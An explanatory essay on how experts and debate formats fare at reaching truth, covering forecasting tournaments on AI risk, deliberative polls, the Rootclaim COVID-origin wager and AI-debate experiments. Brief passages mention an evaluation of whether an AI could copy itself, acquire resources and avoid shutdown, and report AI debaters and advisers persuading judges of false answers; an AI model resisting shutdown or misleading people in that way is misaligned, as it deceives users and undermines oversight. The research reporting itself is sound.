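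The simple averages had also shown little difference between the camps. A gap that appears only after an adjustment can be real, but *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, reports Auspurg and Brüderl's complaint that the original paper never explained why discipline would have hidden it. They ran 84 versions of the analysis, and 81 found no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88 percent of them, using a looser standard of significance. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

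The evidence for political bias in these estimates is weak. It depends on a debatable adjustment, and one of the groups compared has nine teams. The estimates are also a poor test of political loyalty, because a positive estimate is not the "pro-immigration" answer for everyone. A reader of the blog post remarks that libertarians may welcome immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for the welfare state. But the data are too limited to show that politics had no influence. Each side of the dispute tested its result against many alternatives, and the choice of alternatives largely determined the answer.

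### Judges inside and outside their field

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues looked for protection against bias in another profession, the law. They compared how 253 sitting American judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public decided two cases that each depended on the meaning of an ambiguous statute. In one, a group had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Some read that the group was helping immigrants, and others that its members were construction workers. In the other, a police officer had disclosed confidential information about an investigation to a family-planning centre, described to some participants as opposing abortion and to others as supporting abortion rights.

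The law was the same in both versions of each case, so the group's identity should not have mattered, but it did among the public. When the centre supported abortion rights, people with egalitarian and individualist values and people with hierarchical and communitarian values found a violation by the officer about equally often, at 52 and 53 percent. Kahan and his co-authors report that the two groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion, with 60 percent of the egalitarian individualists finding a violation. Law students showed almost as much bias as the public, but the values of judges and lawyers did not affect their decisions.

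The same judges also rated the dangers of climate change, legal marijuana and other risks. Their answers divided along the same cultural lines as the public's. Judges score well above average on the cognitive reflection test, so if careful reasoning in general protected people from bias, it should have protected them here.

Kahan and colleagues explain the difference by pattern recognition. Strong chess players are better than weak ones mainly because thousands of hours of play have taught them to notice promising positions, not because they look further ahead. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought that lawyers acquire a similar "situation sense", which draws their attention to the legally relevant features of a case. Howard Margolis, whose work on expert judgement the study builds on, held that people develop such perception by reviewing their successes and failures. Judges have had this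 training in interpreting statutes but not in assessing claims about the climate.

An older study by Redding and Reppucci fits this account. Law students' views on the death penalty affected whether they would admit research on deterrence as evidence, which is a routine legal ruling, but judges' views did not. The judges' politics did affect whether they thought the death penalty was constitutional, but that question calls for moral judgement, so the influence is not necessarily a bias.

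Kahan and colleagues used only two cases, and part of their sample came from judges who had signed up for online training seminars. The experiment measured whether judges with different values agreed, and people who agree can still be wrong. An ambiguous statute may have no right answer to check their answers against. The result still suggests asking whether an expert regularly works on the kind of question at issue and gets corrected on it. An economist who explains why Parker chose certain states for comparison is using such expertise. The same economist may be no better protected from bias than other voters when an interviewer asks whether the country has become more dangerous.

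### Political forecasters and fame

Commentators on politics mostly answer questions of the latter kind, and they rarely find out how often they were wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, measured their accuracy in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), drawing on 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts (Long Now Foundation, 2007). For each question, Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, experts spread ten points over three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then waited to see what happened. The project ran for almost 20 years.

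Philip Tetlock says the experts he studied were badly overconfident (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book*, Knowledge at Wharton). Neither years of experience nor working within their own specialism made their forecasts noticeably more accurate, and conservatives and liberals did about equally well. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, a result people often leave out when they cite the book to mock experts. Some knowledge helps a great deal, but further specialisation adds more confidence than accuracy.

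The experts' style of thinking made more difference to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many things and combine them tentatively. Foxes were clearly more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own subject, probably because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their one idea.

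The media nevertheless preferred hedgehogs. Suppose two commentators predict many elections in which the favourite has a 60 percent chance of winning. One always puts the favourite's chance at 60 percent, and the other at 90. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the favourite wins, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. The cautious commentator will average 0.24 and the bold one 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying "50 percent" every time. But because both picked the same winners, a viewer who remembers only who called the result will see no difference in accuracy and will probably find the bold one more convincing.

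Fame also protects commentators from their mistakes. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs are overrepresented among people who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions, although their average record is worse. People who make many extreme predictions are sometimes right when nobody else is, and audiences remember those occasions. Hedgehogs also tend to belong to political movements or schools of thought, whose members have little interest in holding them to account.

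Experts who speak publicly on a polarised question are unrepresentative of their field. Editors pick people willing to give a firm answer, who are more likely to be hedgehogs. These experts also spend much of their time arguing for a side, and doing so shifted debaters' beliefs within 15 minutes in the debating competitions. A poll of criminologists would be a better guide to the field's views on permitless carry than two criminologists on television.

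### When informed people argue for months

Tetlock's later work, sponsored by the US intelligence community, identified "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions that resolve within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, asked 80 of them and 89 experts to estimate the chances of global catastrophe. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, superforecasters or experts, and later worked in mixed teams. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they could earn rewards both for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

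The table shows the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active ones. The conditions were close to those under which Mercier and Sperber expect argument to work, since people with different views had a shared reason to find the right answer. However, nobody could check an answer about the year 2100, so nobody could soon be rewarded for being right. The experts were also not neutral, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

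The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 on AI risk, the subject that divided people most. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, and was published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, half of them "concerned" about AI and half "sceptical". The concerned participants were all domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median participant spent 31 hours on the project. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

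Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about 1 percentage point.

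By Bayes' rule, moving someone from 0.12 to 20 percent requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. The careful gun study in the earlier example had a ratio of 3, so a sceptic would need nearly five independent findings of that strength, all pointing the same way, to reach the concerned group's estimate. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous in itself, and each group thought the other had the burden of proof.

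The sceptics and the concerned group were closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was thus about how soon and how suddenly harm might come. The project involved 22 people, selected because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common such deadlocks are. The Institute's researchers drew attention to the method's limits in the subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025).

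By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* breaks the results down by subject. Both groups had expected too much progress in climate technologies such as green hydrogen and far too little in AI. The table shows the average probability they had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

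| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, so knowing the subject helped with AI, though it did not give them an advantage across all the subjects. There were only four AI questions, and one unexpectedly fast advance in AI would affect all of them. The results also did not show whose long-term estimates deserved more trust, because participants who had forecast the near-term questions well were not clearly more or less worried about existential risk than those who had forecast them badly.

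## Which forms of debate bring people closer to the truth

The forecasters and experts in the AI-risk collaboration barely changed their minds, although they were well informed and wanted to be right. On some other questions, a short discussion is enough to bring most of a group from the wrong answer to the right one. The difference depends partly on the question and partly on how people argue, and people can change only the latter.

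### A puzzle that groups solve better than individuals

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a logic puzzle called the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must work out which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

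Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 4 could break it, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, to 143 undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 percent solved it, compared with 75 percent of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9 percent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40 percent of groups that size will include someone who can. Even if that person always convinced the rest, this would account for only about half of the groups' success, so some groups probably found the answer through discussion. The estimate is rough because 9 percent of 32 is only three people.

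Later experiments suggest that people recognise the right argument when they hear it. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against their own answers to puzzles with provable solutions. Many switched to the right answer, and hardly any to a wrong one. In group discussions, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when another member was more confident.

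Groups do less well when nobody can prove an answer. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a rule. The groups rejected implausible rules as well as the best of the four individuals did, but they found the right rule only as well as the second best. One example can show that a proposed rule is wrong, but a member who has found the right rule cannot prove it to the others, because no number of examples is enough.

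Contested technical topics are harder still. Anyone can check the argument about the 7 by looking at the cards, but no single remark can settle whether permitless carry raises violent crime. The answer depends on many studies, and listeners have to take most of what those studies report on trust.

Someone also has to make the right argument. Jones and colleagues used physics and logic questions that had provable answers too, but an AI arguing for a false answer still did well, with nobody in the conversation to point out the flaw.

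### Deliberative polls

Ordinary opinion polls ask people about subjects they may never have thought about. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what a cross-section of the public would think if they knew more about a subject and had discussed it. Organisers interview a random sample of people and invite them to spend a weekend together. According to openDemocracy, participants receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts and politicians. They answer the same questionnaire before and after the weekend.

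One such event brought 523 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions at home (*America in One Room*). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and became less hostile to each other. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports that participants went back to their earlier policy views during the 2020 election campaign, but their greater intention to vote and their changed choice of candidate persisted.

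The political scientist Arthur Lupia has asked whether a weekend of organized discussion does anything that a newspaper could not, and whether its effects last for weeks and months. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home and learned nothing cannot show whether a newspaper would have worked as well, so some researchers have given a control group the same information without the discussion. At a pilot citizens' assembly in Ireland, they found that the discussion had an effect of its own.

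An experiment around New Haven, Connecticut, suggests that discussion changes opinions more when people have not already heard the arguments. Participants discussed two local issues, the expansion of an airport and a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Half began with the airport and half with revenue sharing, so researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not yet reached it. Discussion changed opinions about revenue sharing much more than opinions about the airport. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, notes that the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Most Americans have already heard the usual arguments about guns, so a weekend's discussion of permitless carry would probably change fewer minds than a weekend on an obscure question.

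Deliberative polls measure how opinions change, not whether they become more accurate. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) found that a three-day event made a sample of EU citizens more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change than a control group. Becoming greener may reflect a better grasp of climate science, but a more liberal view of immigration is neither true nor false. Sanders examined five possible mechanisms for the changes but found no satisfactory explanation.

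Deliberative polls remove several problems of public debate. Everybody hears both sides, no algorithm or editor promotes the most outrageous claim, and participants can question the experts. But participants still cannot check what the experts tell them. Balanced briefing materials can also mislead when the evidence is lopsided, as balanced television panels do, unless the organisers say which side has the stronger evidence.

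### Agreeing beforehand on what would settle the question

Adversarial collaborations like the one on AI risk often include a neutral colleague to mediate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it to resolve a dispute about income and happiness. He and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. But in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using a different measure, found that it keeps rising.

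In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) together reanalysed Killingsworth's data. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising with income among the rest. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happy answer, so the questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Each side had been partly right, and both learned why their results differed.

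The method has worked less well on larger questions. *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) used brain recordings from 256 people to test two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions in advance. The results contradicted important predictions of each theory, but neither camp gave up its theory.

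Agreeing on a method before seeing the results prevents the common mistake of judging a study by whether its conclusion is welcome. People can still reinterpret the results afterwards. This approach also needs a question that data can answer within a few years, which the AI-risk collaboration did not have.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversational version called double crux, which Duncan Sabien describes in *Double Crux* (2016). A person's crux is a belief that, if it turned out to be false, would change their mind about the main question. Two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes, then for one they share, and investigate that instead of the original question.

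Suppose Ann thinks that permitless carry raises violent crime and Ben doubts it. They find that both their views depend largely on whether the comparison between states is fair, meaning that crime in the states that changed their laws would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the comparison states.

| | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the comparison is fair | 90% | 10% | |
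| Belief that the laws raise crime, now | 84% | 17% | 67 points |
| The same belief if the comparison proves fair | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| The same belief if it proves unfair | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Ann's 84 percent is the average of 90 and 30, weighted by how likely she thinks the comparison is to be fair. Ben's 17 percent comes from the same calculation with his figures. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the comparison is fair, so most of it will disappear once they find out, whatever the answer.

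Many disagreements have no crux like this. The participants in the AI-risk collaboration searched hard for one, but even the best they found would have closed little of the gap. People may also be wrong about their own cruxes. Nyhan describes people who accepted a corrected fact but kept their opinion, which suggests that the opinion did not depend on the fact. The evidence for double crux comes mostly from the experience of people who teach and use it, so it is hard to say how often it works. But trying it takes little effort, and someone who cannot name anything that would change their mind has learned something about their belief.

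### A wager on the origin of COVID-19

Two people who disagree can try to convince a judge. The best-documented recent example is a debate over the origin of COVID-19, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Alexander held the stakes for a $1,000 fee.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by applying Bayes' rule to every piece of evidence. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had researched the question in his spare time, accepted that bet and argued that the virus had reached people from animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan market.

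Both sides accepted two judges, the microbiologist Will van Treuren and the mathematician Eric Stansifer, and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three sessions covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented prepared arguments, and then the judges questioned the debaters and the debaters questioned each other for three hours. The biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin replaced Wilf in the genetics session.

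This left time to follow an argument through several replies. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient was a market vendor, as were the next four and half of the next 40. Wilf replied that doctors had found those cases because they were looking for people connected to the market. Miller answered that the authorities had not started doing so until 30 December, after the earliest cases. Wilf also cited 92 possible cases from before the outbreak at the market. Miller replied that World Health Organization investigators had examined those patients and concluded that none had COVID-19. A viewer who heard only Wilf's claim would not have known this. The investigators were more cautious than Miller and could not rule out earlier infections, because antibodies might have faded before they took blood samples (Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*).

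In early 2024 both judges decided for Miller. The judges, the two debaters and two observers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, also tried to quantify the evidence.

| | Odds |
|---|---|
| Peter Miller | 500 quintillion to 1 for animals |
| Eric Stansifer (judge) | 1,300 to 1 for animals |
| Will van Treuren (judge) | 300 to 1 for animals |
| Daniel Filan | 25 to 1 for animals |
| Scott Alexander | 16 to 1 for animals |
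| Saar Wilf | 500 to 1 for the laboratory |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 10 to the 23rd power. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one during the debate, before allowing for human error, and Miller gave his figure to mock the method. Without Miller's figure, the estimates still differ by a factor of almost a million. Even the estimates from the four people with no stake in the result differed by a factor of about 80.

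Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the market evidence. Miller reasoned that an outbreak from animals would naturally begin where people sell wild animals, while a virus from a laboratory could surface anywhere in the city. About one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so he put the likelihood ratio at about 10,000. Wilf thought an escaped virus had at least a 1 percent chance of first being noticed at a busy market, and an outbreak from animals had less than a 3 percent chance of beginning at that market, so his ratio was at most 3. Alexander settled on about 500. All three applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same fact, but nobody has records of enough laboratory leaks in large cities to estimate these probabilities.

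Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of a laboratory leak. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blames how the two sides presented their numbers. He writes that Rootclaim deliberately softened its strongest figures and Miller did not, so judges who split the difference would end up on Miller's side. An honest advocate who allows for error is at a disadvantage against one who does not, as cautious experts are on television. But both judges said their calculations only supplemented their reading of the evidence, and Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was even appropriate.

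The debate had more effect on people who had not bet money on it. Alexander went from about 50 percent to 90 percent confident in an animal origin. On a prediction market, where people bet on future events, the estimated chance that Wilf's side would win started at 70 percent and fell as the videos came out. Bettors on a separate market about the origin itself lowered their estimate of the chance of a laboratory leak only from about 70 to 60 percent. Many of them may not have watched, or may have thought Miller was simply the better debater. Wilf conceded that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone.

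The verdict may still be wrong. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reported that more than 50 superforecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 74 percent, though the debate was one of their sources. In January 2025 the CIA said with "low confidence" that a laboratory origin was more likely (Fortune, 2025). Weissman (2026) argues that an influential study's evidence for a market origin came from errors in its code and logic, and that a minimal correction reverses the result.

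Alexander bet a further $250,000 that two years of new evidence would not lead superforecasters to favour a laboratory origin, and won in 2026. He said he had relied at least as much on people rarely changing their minds as on the evidence (Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*).

The format depends on its judges. Alexander thinks this debate worked because the judges were scientists with relevant knowledge who had not made up their minds. A debate on whether the earth is flat could not have such judges, because anyone competent has already decided. Few public disputes will ever have two experts willing to spend 100 hours on them.

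### Two AI debaters before a human judge

AI systems can argue both sides of a question at almost no cost, so anyone who wanted a debate could have one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether such debates help people judge factual claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

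The 68 judges were members of the public. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. For each claim, a judge first said whether it was true and how sure they were. In the debate version, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the other version, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. All the AI systems could cite reference sources. Here are the percentages of right answers before and after, from 448 sessions of each kind:

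| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, mostly by talking them out of right answers. When the adviser argued against a right answer, 60 percent of mainstream judges gave it up, compared with 39 percent of sceptical judges. Sceptical judges improved with either format, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

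Debate also gave judges a better sense of how far to trust their own answers. On the squared-error score used for forecasters, where lower is better, judges got 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Judges who heard a single adviser were so overconfident that they would have scored better by answering "50 percent" every time.

How debate compares with a single adviser depends heavily on how reliable the adviser is. Based on the researchers' figures, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the true answer and 37 percent when it argued for the false one. An adviser that was right 70 percent of the time would therefore have done as well as the debate, and a more reliable one would have done better. This assumes that people would respond the same way to an adviser that was usually right. Debate is most useful when listeners have no idea whether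 to trust the speaker, as is usual in public disputes.

Other experiments have found larger gains when judges could check part of what they heard. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems debate questions about a story that the judges had not read. A tool showed judges which quotations came from the story. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 percent for people who had no help. Judges did not have to take the verified quotations on trust, but most evidence about vaccines or gun laws does not come in a form that can be checked this way.

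Human judges may not be necessary. When Rahman and colleagues had AI models judge the debates, the models judged about 70 percent correctly, the same as people. Models told to answer as a person with a particular background and beliefs about COVID-19 judged 78.5 percent correctly. These results matter for supervising AI systems, but a listener who lets an AI judge decide is again accepting an answer they cannot check.

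Both debaters in this experiment were copies of the same model, so they were equally skilful, which human opponents rarely are. The researchers also measured judges' answers immediately, and the effects of the AI conversations in earlier experiments had mostly faded within months.

### Software and argument maps

Alexander has praised honest debate as the one weapon that favours the truth, but he does not think software can produce more of it. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he explains why he turns down every request to fund projects that attempt this. Many of these projects are argument maps, diagrams that break an argument into premises and conclusions so that people can see which premise is wrong.

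Alexander objects that real arguments do not have this structure. The premise that lockdowns hurt the economy is not enough to conclude that they are bad. That conclusion also depends on how large the harm is, what lockdowns achieve, and how to weigh the two, and someone who cares mainly about civil rights may consider all of this irrelevant.

He also argues that disputes seldom result from a false fact or a logical fallacy. He took part in a panel on why people disagree about AI risk, and the best answer the panel found was that some people trust theoretical arguments while others expect the world to change slowly. No diagram would show either group its mistake, because neither had made an obvious one. He adds that hardly anyone wants such a tool, because people online want to score points against opponents, and that a debating site is useless until it has enough members to match each one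 with a suitable opponent.

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, which makes argument maps. In her reply, *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, she accepts much of this but says the maps are for others who need to understand the dispute, such as a council member with a vote the next day, rather than for the people arguing. Her organisation's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. It took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, and was unfinished when the money ran out. Joyce replies to the point about lockdowns that each of those further questions gets its own place on the map, with its own evidence. She compares the result to Wikipedia, which also looked unlikely to succeed.

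Readers of Astral Codex Ten defended simpler tools. One argued that shared notes help because people can set a point aside without losing it, have to summarise each other's views in terms both accept, and can concede one point without seeming to lose the whole argument. Another compared debate software to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which did not solve everyone's problems but was far better than what came before. But a third warned that people are right to distrust a long chain of reasoning that reaches a strange conclusion, and that a tool for presenting longer chains will only make them more suspicious.

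Joyce's reply answers the objection that nobody wants to argue on a map, since far more people need to understand disputes than take part in them. Her reply is weaker on the objection about weighing evidence. A map can show a council member every claim about an earthquake at Diablo Canyon and who disputes it, but someone still has to judge how likely the earthquake is. Joyce lists users who value the maps, including a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, but she offers no test of whether using one leads to more accurate beliefs than spending the same time reading. Such a test would be easy to run on questions whose answers are known.
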